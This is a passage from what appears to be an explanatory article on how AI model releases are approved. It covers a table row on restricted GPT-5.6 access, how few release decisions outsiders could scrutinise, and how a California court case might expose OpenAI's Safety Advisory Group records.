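| GPT-5.6 limited to some companies | OpenAI, reportedly at the government's request | No published standard | Neither the standard nor the evidence |

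Outsiders could compare detailed written reasons with the model itself in only two of these eight decisions, the releases of Astra and Fable 5. Even then, they had to rely on the companies' own reports for most of the test results. None of the approvers appears to have published a vote, a dissent or a list of the doubts they accepted.

The California case could change this for OpenAI, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. The most useful records would be the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations from before July and any warnings about monitoring that researchers sent the group. They would show whether the approvers overruled a warning, never received it, or never had to approve the test.
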